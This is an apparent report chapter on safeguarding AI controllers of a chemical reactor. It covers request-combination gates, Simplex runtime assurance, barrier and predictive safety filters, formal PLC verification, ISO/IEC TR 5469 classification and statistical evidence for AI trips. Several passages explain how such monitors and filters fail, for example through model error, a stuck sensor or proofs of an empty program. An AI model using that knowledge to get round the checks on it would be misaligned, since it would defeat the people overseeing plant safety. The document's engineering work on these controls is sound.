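A gate that checks each request separately may approve several that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Suppose the AI is allowed to change both the feed and the cooling water of the example reactor. Each kilogram of feed releases 200 kJ, and the feed starts at 1.1 kg a second.

| Request | Within its own limits? | Heat generated | Heat the jacket can remove |
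|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 220 kW | 300 kW |
| Raise the feed to 1.4 kg a second | Yes | 280 kW | 300 kW |
| Reduce the cooling water | Yes | 280 kW | 240 kW |

After the second request, the reactor generates more heat than the jacket can remove. Either change alone would have been safe, since the original feed generates only 220 kW.

The gate can prevent this if it checks the state that a request would produce. Here it would require the heat generated to stay below the heat the jacket can remove. It would then allow whichever request came first and block the other. Du and colleagues similarly recommend that control systems forbid dangerous combinations of instrument states.

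They also recommend a common lock that lets only one program at a time command an instrument, which would stop two AI systems from changing the reactor at the same moment. But one system could still raise the feed and release the lock, and the other could then reduce the cooling, so the plant needs the combination rule as well.

Engineers can also let ordinary code, rather than the AI, decide the order of steps. Du and colleagues suggest turning repeated procedures into tested routines, so that the agent chooses a routine and a few values. For the reactor, a single request to raise production could increase the cooling first and then the feed. NE 178 requires the plant to reject a request with several changes if any one of them is unacceptable, so the AI could not get the extra feed without the extra cooling.

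Some hazards build up over time without showing in the current readings. If the reactor runs too cold for an hour, unreacted material builds up, yet the temperature and flows may look normal when the AI requests more heat. The gate could keep a running estimate of the unreacted material, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the reaction model used to calculate it.

Zhao and colleagues' tests and ADMITBench both assess one request or action at a time, so neither covers harmful sequences. A plant could look for these in a simulator. If the AI can make 15 different requests, there are 50,625 possible sequences of four, few enough for a fast simulator to try them all and report any that take the tank above 160 °C. In some of those sequences, every reading will still be normal when the last request arrives. To refuse that request, the gate has to predict where the plant is heading. Simplex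 designs also do this, so that they can switch to a trusted controller while it can still keep the plant safe.

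## The case for safeguards that predict and can be proved

A fixed limit on set points does not change with conditions inside the reactor. The 155 °C clamp blocks a set point of 157 °C even when the tank holds too little reactant for a runaway reaction, and allows 154 °C even when scale in the jacket makes that temperature unsafe. The override selector responds to the measured temperature, but at 156 °C it sets the same valve opening whether the tank is cooling or heating up by 2 °C a minute. Some control engineers therefore want the safeguard to calculate, before each action, whether the plant could still stay safe afterwards.

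A safeguard has to check more than whether the next state is within the limits. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that some states satisfy every limit but lead to a violation whatever the controller does next. A tank at 159 °C that is full of reactant and has just lost its cooling water is one example. The safeguard therefore has to keep the plant inside an invariant set, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the plant in the set. Engineers can prove that a safeguard does this by using a mathematical model of the plant, and the proof holds for any plant that behaves like the model.

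### A trusted controller in reserve

Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller act only while a trusted monitor can still keep the system safe. Its best-known form is Simplex, which dates from the late 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process control. The AI is the advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller is the fallback, and a decision module switches between them.

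The decision module has to switch early because the tank keeps heating for a while after the cooling valve opens. Suppose the AI can heat the example reactor by at most 2 °C in one step, and the temperature climbs another 1.5 °C after the fallback takes over. To stay below the 160 °C operating limit, the module has to switch as soon as the temperature passes 156.5 °C (160 − 2 − 1.5).

Engineers have to establish both of those numbers beforehand and prove that the fallback works from every state where it might take over. If the plant's equations and limits are linear, engineers can calculate a suitable fallback and switching rule directly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that there is no direct method for nonlinear plants. An exothermic reactor is strongly nonlinear. Its existing PI loop is the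 obvious fallback, but years of good operation don't prove that the loop can recover from every state an AI might leave the reactor in.

### Keeping a safe plan in store

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need for a proven fallback. In their black-box version of Simplex, neither controller has to be correct, because the decision module checks a complete plan at every step:

1. The AI proposes an action.
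2. The baseline controller extends it into a plan that starts with that action and ends in a state where the plant can remain indefinitely.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe under every disturbance in the model, it replaces the plan in store.
4. The plant carries out the next action of the stored plan.

On the example reactor, the AI might propose more feed. The plan could be to raise the feed for one step, then close it and cool fully. If the simulated temperature stays below 160 °C, the feed goes up. If no safe plan follows from the AI's proposal at the next step, the plant carries out the second action of the stored plan and closes the feed. The same happens if the calculation takes too long or a controller crashes.

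The proof is that the plant starts with a safe plan and only another safe plan can replace it, so the plant has a safe plan to follow at every step. The same proof would hold for a decision module that rejected every proposal. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the AI keeps control throughout if its actions are always recoverable and the baseline controller and decision module always recognise a safe plan when one exists.

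The design was tested on simulated robots and on simulated F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks. In one test, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. In a reactor, the design faces a separate difficulty because the stored actions are fixed in advance and cannot respond to new measurements. If disturbances can add 0.4 °C per step, a ten-step plan must allow for up to 4 °C of drift. The plant may also lose production each time it falls back on the stored plan.

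### A limit that tightens as the danger gets closer

Simplex either accepts the AI's action or replaces it. A safety filter changes the action as little as possible. One kind uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the reactor, let

h = 160 − T

where T is the tank's temperature, so h is the number of degrees left before the operating limit. At each step k, the filter picks the action u closest to the AI's proposal u_AI:

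minimise (u − u_AI)²

subject to h(k+1) − h(k) ≥ −α(h(k))

The function α is zero at zero, increases with h and is never larger than h. Schoellig and colleagues give this general form. Choosing α(h) = 0.25h turns the condition into

h(k+1) ≥ 0.75 h(k)

so the tank may use up at most a quarter of its remaining margin in one step.

Suppose the temperature changes by 0.5u + d per step, where u is the control action (positive for less cooling, negative for more) and d is a disturbance. At 156 °C, h is 4. The filter requires h to be at least 3 after the next step, so the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C. If the AI proposes an action of 6 and d is zero, the tank would heat by 3 °C to 159 °C, which is still below the limit, but the filter cuts the action to 2. If the AI keeps proposing 6, the temperature rises to 157, 157.75 and then about 158.3 °C, in smaller and smaller steps, and never reaches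 160 °C.

Now suppose d can be as high as 0.4 °C per step. The filter has to leave room for it, so 0.5u + 0.4 ≤ 1 and the action falls to 1.2. In general,

u ≤ 0.5h − 2d_max

where d_max is the largest disturbance. For this simple reactor, the filter is therefore just a clamp whose limit moves with the temperature, and a PLC could calculate it in one line. The extra caution has a cost. If the disturbance never comes, the filter stops the tank at 158.4 °C, and the plant cannot use the last 1.6 °C below the operating limit.

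The guarantee also requires that there is always an action that satisfies the condition. Suppose full cooling lowers the temperature by 2 °C per step, but the reaction can sometimes raise it by 2.5 °C. At 160 °C, no action would then be enough. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes barrier functions as easy to use and identifies the main difficulty as finding one that is valid when the control action is limited. The reactor's engineers might have to choose a lower limit, or one that depends on how much reactant is in the tank.

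Delay is another problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a limit on position when the controller can only set acceleration. Even unlimited force cannot satisfy the basic barrier condition, because the action doesn't affect position directly. Cooling water poses a similar problem if it must cool the jacket before it can cool the tank. More elaborate barrier functions can handle such delays.

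Even a valid filter can make control worse. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible side effects: endless oscillation, variables that grow without bound, and new, unwanted points where the system can settle. The reactor could get stuck at such a point at 158.4 °C, within its limit but 8.4 degrees above its normal set point. The AI would keep commanding more heat, and the filter would block it at every step.

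### Planning several steps ahead

A predictive safety filter handles delay by looking further ahead. At each step it searches for a series of N actions:

minimise (u₀ − u_AI)²

subject to

- x₀ = the plant's present state
- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) for each step of the plan
- every limit on temperatures, flows and valves, at each step
- x_N in S_f

Here x is the state, f is the plant model and S_f is a small terminal set in which a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe indefinitely. As in model predictive control, the plant carries out only the first action of each plan before the filter plans again. However, the filter aims to stay close to the AI's proposal instead of a production target. If a safe plan can start with the AI's action, the filter passes that action unchanged.

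Suppose every action on the reactor takes effect one step late. The tank is at 156 °C, and an earlier action will heat it to 158 °C whatever happens now. The barrier rule requires the next temperature to be at most 157 °C, so no action can satisfy it. The predictive filter also predicts the temperature one step later, which is 158 + 0.5u, where u is the current action. It reduces the AI's action from 6 to 4, which brings the tank exactly to the 160 °C limit, and plans an action of zero to hold it there. This is safe only if there are no disturbances, so a real filter would plan for a lower limit.

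Prediction also lets the plant run closer to its targets. In a temperature-control simulation in *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025), a filter that planned 40 steps ahead brought two temperatures closer to their 20 °C target than a standard barrier filter did, and both filters kept to the limits. Planning takes longer to compute, but an approximation calculated in advance cut the average computing time by a factor of 10 to 100 with similar performance.

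Schoellig and colleagues explain that the predictive filter needs more computing than the barrier filter because it solves a problem with N stages at every step, while the barrier filter solves a small problem with one condition. For a linear plant with simple limits, the predictive problem is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation. For a nonlinear plant such as a reactor, the problem is harder, and the solver may not find the best solution.

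A third method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, calculates the largest possible safe set in advance on a grid of states. It gives the AI the most freedom, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. A reactor model with ten variables and 50 grid values for each would need about 10¹⁷ points, which rules the method out for most process units unless engineers simplify the model.

### When the model is wrong

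All of these guarantees depend on the model. Suppose the engineers assumed no disturbance, but scale in the jacket leaves an extra 0.4 °C of heat in the tank at every step. The barrier filter still aims for h(k+1) = 0.75 h(k), but the real result is

h(k+1) = 0.75 h(k) − 0.4

If the AI keeps sending commands for more heat, the tank warms from 156 °C, passes 160 °C on the fifth step and settles at 161.6 °C, even though the code works as designed.

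Some errors do less harm. If the action has twice the expected effect and there is no disturbance, the margin halves at each step and the tank never reaches 160 °C. It crosses the limit only if the effect is more than four times what was expected. So the filter tolerates a large error in the effect of the action but not a small, steady error in the heat balance. Engineers would have to work out for each plant which errors the filter tolerates.

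The usual remedy is to include the uncertainty in the calculation, as with the 0.4 °C allowance. Barrier filters use a stricter condition, and predictive filters tighten the limits along the plan. Both need a bound on how wrong the model can be, and a generous bound reduces production. Learning the model from data doesn't avoid the problem. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) combined a learned model with a barrier filter. There were no violations when balancing a pole on a cart, a standard simple test, but on more complex simulated walking tasks the filter reduced violations only in some settings.

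A plant can at least check the bound while it runs, by having the controller compare the measured temperature after each step with what the model predicts if there is no disturbance. If the tank is more than 0.4 °C hotter than predicted, the bound is wrong and the proof no longer applies, even if the tank is only at 152 °C. The controller could then disconnect the AI and return to conventional control while there is still plenty of margin. This check relies on the same thermometer as the filter, so a stuck sensor could defeat both.

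### Tests on simulated processes

*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a predictive filter on a simulated bioreactor in which living cells make an antibody. At least 35% of the product had to carry a certain sugar structure to meet the quality standard, and running close to that limit was most economical. The filter planned three steps of five minutes each, which left plenty of time for the calculation.

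In a first comparison, the average penalty for violations and for operating away from the optimum fell from 1.43 without the filter to 1.06 with it. Violations remained frequent because the filter could not predict disturbances and its model was inexact. A wide safety margin eliminated them but raised the penalty to 1.28, because the process ran too far from the optimum. Wang and colleagues then had the system learn its own margin by trying slightly larger and smaller values and measuring the penalty. The average penalty fell to 0.53, compared with 1.34 for the same controller without the filter.

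That is a good result for product quality. But the system learns the margin partly from violations, so the method isn't suitable for a limit the plant must never cross, such as the temperature at which a reactor runs away. Engineers would need to set the margin for such a limit before connecting the AI.

Safe reinforcement learning instead trains the AI itself to respect the limits. The standard version allows a set average number of violations and trains the AI to maximize reward within that allowance. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that this guarantee is only statistical. It keeps expected violations low over many runs but doesn't prevent any particular one. An AI allowed an average of one violation per hundred batches could overheat the reactor in the next batch and still meet its target.

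The simulated polymerisation reactor described earlier shows how hard such training can be. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* describes 288 AI controllers trained to operate the reactor directly, with penalties for breaking limits. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches. The best of these broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through and took longer per batch than a fixed recipe. The controllers that only tuned the recipe's parameters broke no limits and finished more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe.

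No safety filter was involved, so the improvement came from giving the AI fewer and better-structured choices. Fifty batches without a violation prove much less than a filter's theorem would. At 95% confidence, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in 17 batches. But this evidence doesn't depend on someone having found a valid barrier function. A plant could use both methods, with a recipe-based AI that rarely requests anything dangerous and a filter that checks its requests.

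All these results come from simulators, where the researchers know the true process and can choose how far the filter's model differs from it. On a real reactor, nobody knows that difference exactly.

### Filters for language-model agents

A language-model agent may express its action in words, but an ordinary safety filter can only adjust numbers. In October 2025, Pandya, Bland and colleagues extended safety filters to such agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They argue that most guardrails for language models can only refuse an action, and that refusing is sometimes dangerous. Someone has to steer a car that is heading for an obstacle, just as someone has to close the feed to a reactor that has lost its cooling.

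Pandya and colleagues' filter has a learned monitor, which estimates whether the agent could still avoid failure after a proposed action, and a learned fallback, which supplies a safer action if the agent could not. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using real consequences such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

When this model drove a simulated car by itself, it failed in 18.8% of runs. GPT-5, with little time to reason, failed in 59.4%, though today's models would probably do better. A filter with direct access to the simulator's true state failed in 13.2%, so the task was sometimes hard even with perfect information. The learned monitor was also too optimistic, catching only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover.

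These filters therefore have the structure of a safety filter but not its guarantee. They also need a simulator that predicts consequences reliably. A process plant can often avoid the problem, because the agent's words eventually become a set point or a valve position, and a conventional filter can check that number whatever reasons the agent gives for it.

### Proving the safeguard's own code

A filter proved correct on paper can still fail if a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus. Testing may miss this mistake because it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Formal verification uses mathematics to check a program against a written requirement for every possible input.

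PLCverif, a tool from the particle physics laboratory CERN, formally verifies PLC programs. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at GSI, a German accelerator centre, to check a program that keeps people out of areas where particle beams produce radiation. The program has too many possible configurations to test them all.

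GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it. This separation follows IEC 61511, which recommends independent validation of critical software. The standard also recommends formal methods for writing requirements. Whenever the program and the requirements did not match, the teams worked out which was wrong, corrected it and checked again, until the two matched. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, this was the first time one organisation had trusted another to verify a complete safety-critical PLC project.

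The program also used ready-made functions whose code the PLC's manufacturer keeps secret. The verifiers ran these functions in a simulator, recorded their behaviour and wrote replacements that behaved the same way in every simulated scenario. The proof therefore depends on the real functions also matching the replacements in scenarios that were not simulated. Many industrial controllers contain such functions, so a plant that wants to verify its AI safeguard should ask the supplier which functions have hidden code.

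Newer tools are faster and can prove more. By default, PLCverif checks a program only up to a chosen number of scans. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) uses k-induction to cover every future scan. This method first shows that nothing goes wrong in the first k scans, then that k good scans in a row always lead to another good one. Unlike PLCverif, the tool can also read ladder diagrams, a graphical notation very common in North American and Japanese factories.

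PLCverif can also prove properties for all scans, using a slower program, nuXmv. On programs with two timers, the new tool took less than 0.2 seconds and nuXmv took 85 to 107 seconds. With eight timers, the new tool still took less than 0.2 seconds, while nuXmv had not finished after two minutes. The new tool is fast enough that engineers could repeat the proof after every change to a safeguard. But it is a prototype, and its ladder-diagram version doesn't support decimal numbers, so engineers would have to write a clamp at 155.5 °C as 1555 tenths of a degree.

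Formal verification still takes expertise, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that some organisations may lack the resources for it. A plant could use an AI to help prove that the code limiting another AI meets its requirements. If a separate program checks each proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People would still have to read the requirements, because the checker would accept a correct proof that the code meets the wrong requirement.

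### Proofs of the wrong thing

An earlier version of the Manchester tool could produce worthless proofs. When it read a ladder diagram in the graphical format that most editors export, it silently produced an empty program. Every variable stayed at zero, so the pump never ran. That made a rule such as "the pump runs only if the pool is low" true, and the tool reported the program as safe. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-GraphPLC*, disclosed the problem and fixed it for programs without timers or counters, and ESBMC-PLC+ later added support for those. Engineers can guard against such errors by also running the tool on a false claim, such as that the reactor's set point never exceeds 146 °C. If the tool reports that claim as proved, it isn't checking the real program.

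The requirement can also be wrong. One test program for ESBMC-PLC+ runs motor A, waits, then stops it and starts motor B. The tool proved the first requirement, that the two motors never run together. It found a violation of the second, that B never runs while A is off, which Dantas and colleagues call a real safety defect. But A is always either on or off, so the two requirements together forbid B from ever running. The mistake seems to be in the second requirement rather than the program. If a programmer had changed the code until both proofs succeeded, motor B would never have started.

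For the example reactor, a claim that the filter keeps the plant safe combines four separate claims:

| Claim | How engineers can support it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The code never passes an action above 0.5h − 0.8 | Formal verification | A fault in the verifier, the compiler or the hardware |
| This rule keeps the modelled tank below 160 °C | A mathematical proof | Too little cooling to carry out the required action |
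| The real tank behaves like the model | Plant tests and continuous comparison | Scale, a new feed or a sticking valve |
| The plant is safe below 160 °C | Hazard analysis | A hazard that nobody identified |

Formal verification covers only the first row, but it is still useful because it removes one source of systematic failure. It works best on short, simple code, so it suits the one-line barrier rule better than a predictive filter that has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Black-box Simplex is a compromise in which the complicated solver can remain unproved and engineers verify only the smaller program that checks its plans.

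Neither program can detect when the model no longer matches the plant, unless engineers add the temperature comparison described above. The trip at 170 °C only compares one temperature with one number, so it still works when the filter's model is wrong.

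## The case for AI inside the safety function itself

The simplicity that makes the 170 °C trip dependable also limits what it can detect. If a runaway starts in a badly mixed corner of the tank, or a flange leaks solvent vapour onto the floor, the trip's thermometer may read 150 °C for some time. An operator watching a camera feed would recognise a flame at once, but the trip would not act until the fire had heated the liquid in the tank.

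In the arrangements described so far, AI runs the process or advises on it, and a simpler system protects people from its mistakes. Supporters of giving AI some of that protective role argue that a trained network can recognise a leak, a flame or the start of a runaway that conventional trips miss or catch late, and so should have the authority to shut the plant down.

The gain could be large. If the example reactor is heating up by 1 °C a minute and a network detects the runaway at 156 °C, it closes the feed valve 14 minutes before the ordinary trip would at 170 °C. The reaction is then about half as fast as it would be at the trip temperature, so the emergency cooling has much less heat to remove.

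### Sensing, deciding and acting

AI could have a role in each part of a safety function: the sensor, the logic and the final element.

In sensing, AI can produce a measurement that no single instrument gives. It might classify a camera picture as "flame" or "no flame", or estimate the unreacted material in the tank from the past hour's feed and cooling. Conventional logic then acts on the result. The safety function still depends on the network as much as if the network had made the decision itself, because the logic will not respond to a fire if the network reports "no flame".

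The network uses many readings to determine whether to trip. It might react to a slight temperature rise combined with an unusual valve position and falling coolant flow, none of which would set off an alarm alone.

AI has the least to contribute to the action itself, because the feed valve only has to close. It could compare how long the valve takes to close in each test and warn when it starts to stick. It could also choose between responses, such as which section of pipe to isolate, but a wrong choice could make things worse. A conventional function has one response, which engineers have studied in advance.

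Engineers may not need a network to detect an early runaway. They could program the SIS to trip if the tank is above 155 °C and has warmed by at least 4 °C in five minutes. That rule would catch the runaway described above at least as early as the network, and engineers could test every part of it. The case for AI is stronger for detecting flames and leaks on camera, because nobody can write a short rule for what a fire looks like.

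### How ISO and IEC classify AI in safety

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC published the main guidance on this subject in January 2024. It is a technical report numbered TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), and India adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that shuts down the reactor
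- safety functions without AI that protect AI-controlled equipment, such as the 170 °C trip behind an optimiser
- AI that helps engineers develop safety functions, such as a language model that writes the trip's program

TR 5469 then gives an example classification scheme with two scales. The first, usage level, depends on how closely the AI is involved in a safety decision. The reactor examples in the table are invented.

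| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network warns that the feed valve is sticking |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes the trip's program |
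| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A language model suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation and control to have no effect on it | A model on the business network forecasts energy prices |

The second scale is the technology class, which depends on whether engineers know how to assure the technology. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula with hand-chosen coefficients would usually qualify. Existing standards cover Class II only partly, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods to cover the rest. They know of no sufficient methods for Class III.

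One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements suited to the use | No adequate methods known in January 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

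At levels A1 to C, the AI must also finish learning before it goes into service. Only level D allows it to keep learning while it runs. The scheme doesn't set the SIL, because a plant needs the same amount of risk reduction whether or not the protection uses AI.

For Class II, engineers work through three stages: collecting data, learning from it and producing outputs. At each stage they decide what properties the system needs, how to check them and what result is good enough. For a flame camera, they might require pictures of every type of fire in the hazard analysis, by day, at night and through steam, with a minimum number of each. At the output stage, they might require a shutdown within two seconds of a visible flame. They then have to connect these criteria to the risk the plant can tolerate in an overall safety argument.

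### Placing two systems

The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. The learned optimiser that requested 175 °C would do that, even though the conventional SIS guarding it is separate. It therefore belongs at level C rather than level D, unless engineers can show that it has no effect on the safety function.

Control-layer safeguards help make that case because they control the AI's behaviour. A clamp at 155 °C prevents the request for 175 °C from reaching the trip. The clamp doesn't complete the case for level D, since a permitted set point of 154 °C could still lead to a trip if scale has built up in the jacket.

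This matters most for optimisers based on large language models. If such a model is in Class III, the scheme has no adequate set of methods for using it at level C, even with a conventional SIS behind it. The owner would have to restrict the model until it qualified for level D, or find enough evidence to treat it as Class II.

A neural network that triggers a shutdown is at level A1 if the hazard analysis relies on it. It is probably in Class II at best, so it needs the full set of extra evidence. However, a note in TR 5469 also assigns level C to any AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. If the conventional trip already provides all the protection the plant needs, the network can be added at level C. The same camera and software could therefore be at A1 in one plant and at C in another.

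### What the standards allow in late 2026

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees. ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024, and the comment period for the committee draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any of the three parts yet. Kindermann (2025), who works at the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that everybody was eager for rules on AI in functional safety, and that the committees were writing them while debate continued.

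IEC 61508 is also changing. It matters to process plants because IEC 61511 refers developers to it for new safety devices and for safety programs written in general-purpose languages. The final vote on part 1 of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed it as in development in mid-November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

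The new edition will define the technology classes but leave most of the detail on AI to other documents. BSI's draft scope for part 1 covers Class I software, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, developers of Class II systems will have to wait for that specification. The draft also allows a SIL for hardware that runs software of any class, so a computer's SIL certificate is not evidence that the network running on it makes good decisions.

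People sometimes cite the 2010 edition as a ban on AI above SIL 1. Its part on software does have an entry for AI in a table of design techniques:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation for or against | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique after justifying it and agreeing the reasons with the assessor. The entry also concerns a different kind of AI, which part 7 describes as systems that forecast and correct faults while the plant runs, using rules that could come directly from the specification. Such systems resemble the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s much more than a network trained to recognise flames. ISO and IEC put the entry under review for the next edition.

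The standard's ordinary requirements are a bigger obstacle for a neural network. For example, developers have to trace each safety requirement through to the software that meets it. ISO and IEC note that this is hard when the requirement is to detect every pedestrian on a road, because nobody can list all the forms a pedestrian might take. A requirement to detect every fire has the same problem. A narrower requirement, such as detecting a flame at least 30 cm high within 20 metres, would be easier to trace and test, but it would leave smaller fires uncovered.

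### Three hundred runaways

Developers can't look up a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a neural network as they can for a valve, so they have to rely much more on counting how often the network succeeds.

The calculation is the one that gave about 300 abnormal situations for AI advice. If p is the limit on the network's failure rate that its developers want to prove with 95% confidence, the network has to pass n independent demands without a failure, where

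(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a PFD below 0.01, n is 299.

| Claim | Demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1, the threshold for SIL 1 | 29 |
| PFD below 0.01, the threshold for SIL 2 | 299 |
| PFD below 0.001, the threshold for SIL 3 | 2,995 |

If the network misses one runaway, it needs 473 demands in total to support the same claim of 0.01. That 0.01 also has to cover the whole function, so if the sensors and the valve account for half of it, the network's share is 0.005 and it needs 598 demands without a failure.

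A reactor with one demand a year would take about three centuries to produce 299 demands. A company with 100 identical reactors could collect them in three years, but only by exposing the network to real runaways. A more capable network wouldn't shorten the test, because even one that never fails needs 299 demands to show that it fails less than once in a hundred.

Engineers could run these tests in simulation, which TR 5469 supports for tests that are too dangerous or expensive to run on real equipment. A computer could simulate 299 runaways in an afternoon, but the calculation is valid only if the test cases are independent and resemble what the plant will face. If all 299 are small variations on a failed cooling pump, they provide strong evidence about failed cooling pumps but almost none about a contaminated feed. Engineers therefore also have to show that the simulator behaves like the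 plant and that its scenarios cover the hazards identified in the hazard analysis.

### Accidents missing from the data

The scarcity of accidents also makes training difficult. ISO and IEC write that "what is not in the data cannot be learned," and ten years of records from a well-run reactor may contain no runaway at all. Developers can add simulated accidents and make rare, severe events more common in the training data than in real operation. However, a simulator only contains reactions that someone already knows about, so it would have left out the one that burst Hendershot's waste pipe.

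Another approach is to train the network only on normal operation and have it shut the plant down when conditions look abnormal. It needs no accident data and could react to a danger nobody had foreseen. But a start-up, a new feed supplier or a cleaning cycle may look just as abnormal as a real danger. The network would shut the plant down for many harmless changes, or the developers would have to make it so tolerant that it missed some dangerous ones.

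Correcting a network can also have side effects. If a flame camera misses fires behind steam, its developers can retrain it on pictures of such fires. But the retraining may change how it responds to every other kind of fire, so the developers have to repeat all the tests. In conventional software, engineers try to keep protections separate so that they can test each one alone.

Even an unchanged network can perform worse as its surroundings change. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, perhaps because a technician has fitted a new sensor with a different offset or dirt has collected on the camera lens. In concept drift, the correct answer changes even though the inputs may look the same, as when a new catalyst makes a previously harmless temperature pattern dangerous. The 299 successful demands would then be evidence about conditions that no longer exist. The network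 may also give no warning, since classifiers often produce wrong answers with high confidence.

Engineers could use several networks, just as they use several thermometers. If each of three networks missed one runaway in ten and their errors were independent, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But networks trained on the same records have the same gaps, and all three might miss the same one in ten. ISO and IEC recommend varying the teams, training data, labels and sensors. Using different network designs may not be enough, because small input changes that cause errors in one design often cause errors in others.

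### A trip that AI can add but never block

Supporters have a reply to most of these objections. They would keep the conventional trip and let the network request a shutdown as well:

shut down if (temperature ≥ 170 °C) or (network detects danger)

The network cannot delay or cancel the conventional trip, so if it misses a runaway, the plant still has the protection it had before. Suppose the conventional function has a PFD of 0.01 and the network misses 30% of runaways. If the two fail independently, the combined PFD is 0.003. If the network detects nothing, the PFD is still 0.01. The plant can therefore benefit from the network without a record of 299 demands, as long as it doesn't rely on the 0.003 figure.

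The network needs its own computer, wired to an SIS input that can only request a shutdown, so that a software crash or an intruder on that computer cannot disable the conventional trip. Engineers also have to decide whether losing the computer's signal should shut down the plant or only raise an alarm. A shutdown means that every crash halts production, while an alarm leaves the plant running without the extra protection until someone repairs the computer.

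The main drawback is false shutdowns. A camera system that checks one picture a second checks about 31.5 million a year. If it falsely detects a flame in one picture in a million, it shuts the reactor down about 32 times a year. If each shutdown loses a day's production, the plant loses about a month of output a year. Requiring ten positive pictures in a row would prevent shutdowns caused by brief flickers, but not those caused by low sunlight or a welder working in view of the camera for half an hour.

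False shutdowns can also affect safety. Closing the reactor's feed valve is safe in almost any state, but other shutdowns disturb neighbouring units, and each restart takes the plant through conditions its operators see less often. Staff may also disconnect the network if it raises five false alarms in a month.

A plant could reduce the number of false trips by requiring confirmation from a conventional instrument. For a runaway, the network might be allowed to trip only when the tank is above 155 °C. This would lose little protection, because a dangerous runaway will usually pass that temperature anyway. For a gas leak, waiting for a gas detector to confirm what the camera sees would defeat the camera's purpose, because it could no longer protect against leaks that drift past the detector.

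False shutdowns are much easier to measure than missed accidents, because a plant runs normally nearly all the time. Engineers can run the network without connecting it to the valve and record each time it would have tripped the plant. Three years without a false trip would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a year, and ten similar plants could collect that evidence in about four months.

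The reply also depends on the conventional protection staying as it was. Suppose the network performs well for two years and the company raises the conventional trip from 170 to 180 °C to avoid interruptions, reasoning that the network always acts first. The plant now relies on the network to catch a runaway in time. This moves the network from level C to level A1, and the owner now needs the evidence that using it only as an extra trip was meant to make unnecessary.

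## How much risk reduction a control-layer safeguard may claim

An owner who raises the trip from 170 to 180 °C because a network usually acts first is giving that network credit for protecting the plant. Supporters of closed-loop AI want similar credit for control-layer safeguards such as the clamp or the request check, because otherwise the plant's safety calculation counts only the alarm, the SIS and the relief valve as protection against the AI's mistakes. Functional safety already limits the credit for a protection layer in an ordinary control system (BPCS) to a tenfold reduction in risk.

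### Multiplying the layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a calculation that many companies use to decide how much protection a hazard needs. It starts from an initiating event, such as a failed control loop, and multiplies the event's frequency f by the PFD of each independent layer that could stop it from becoming an accident:

accident frequency = f × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃

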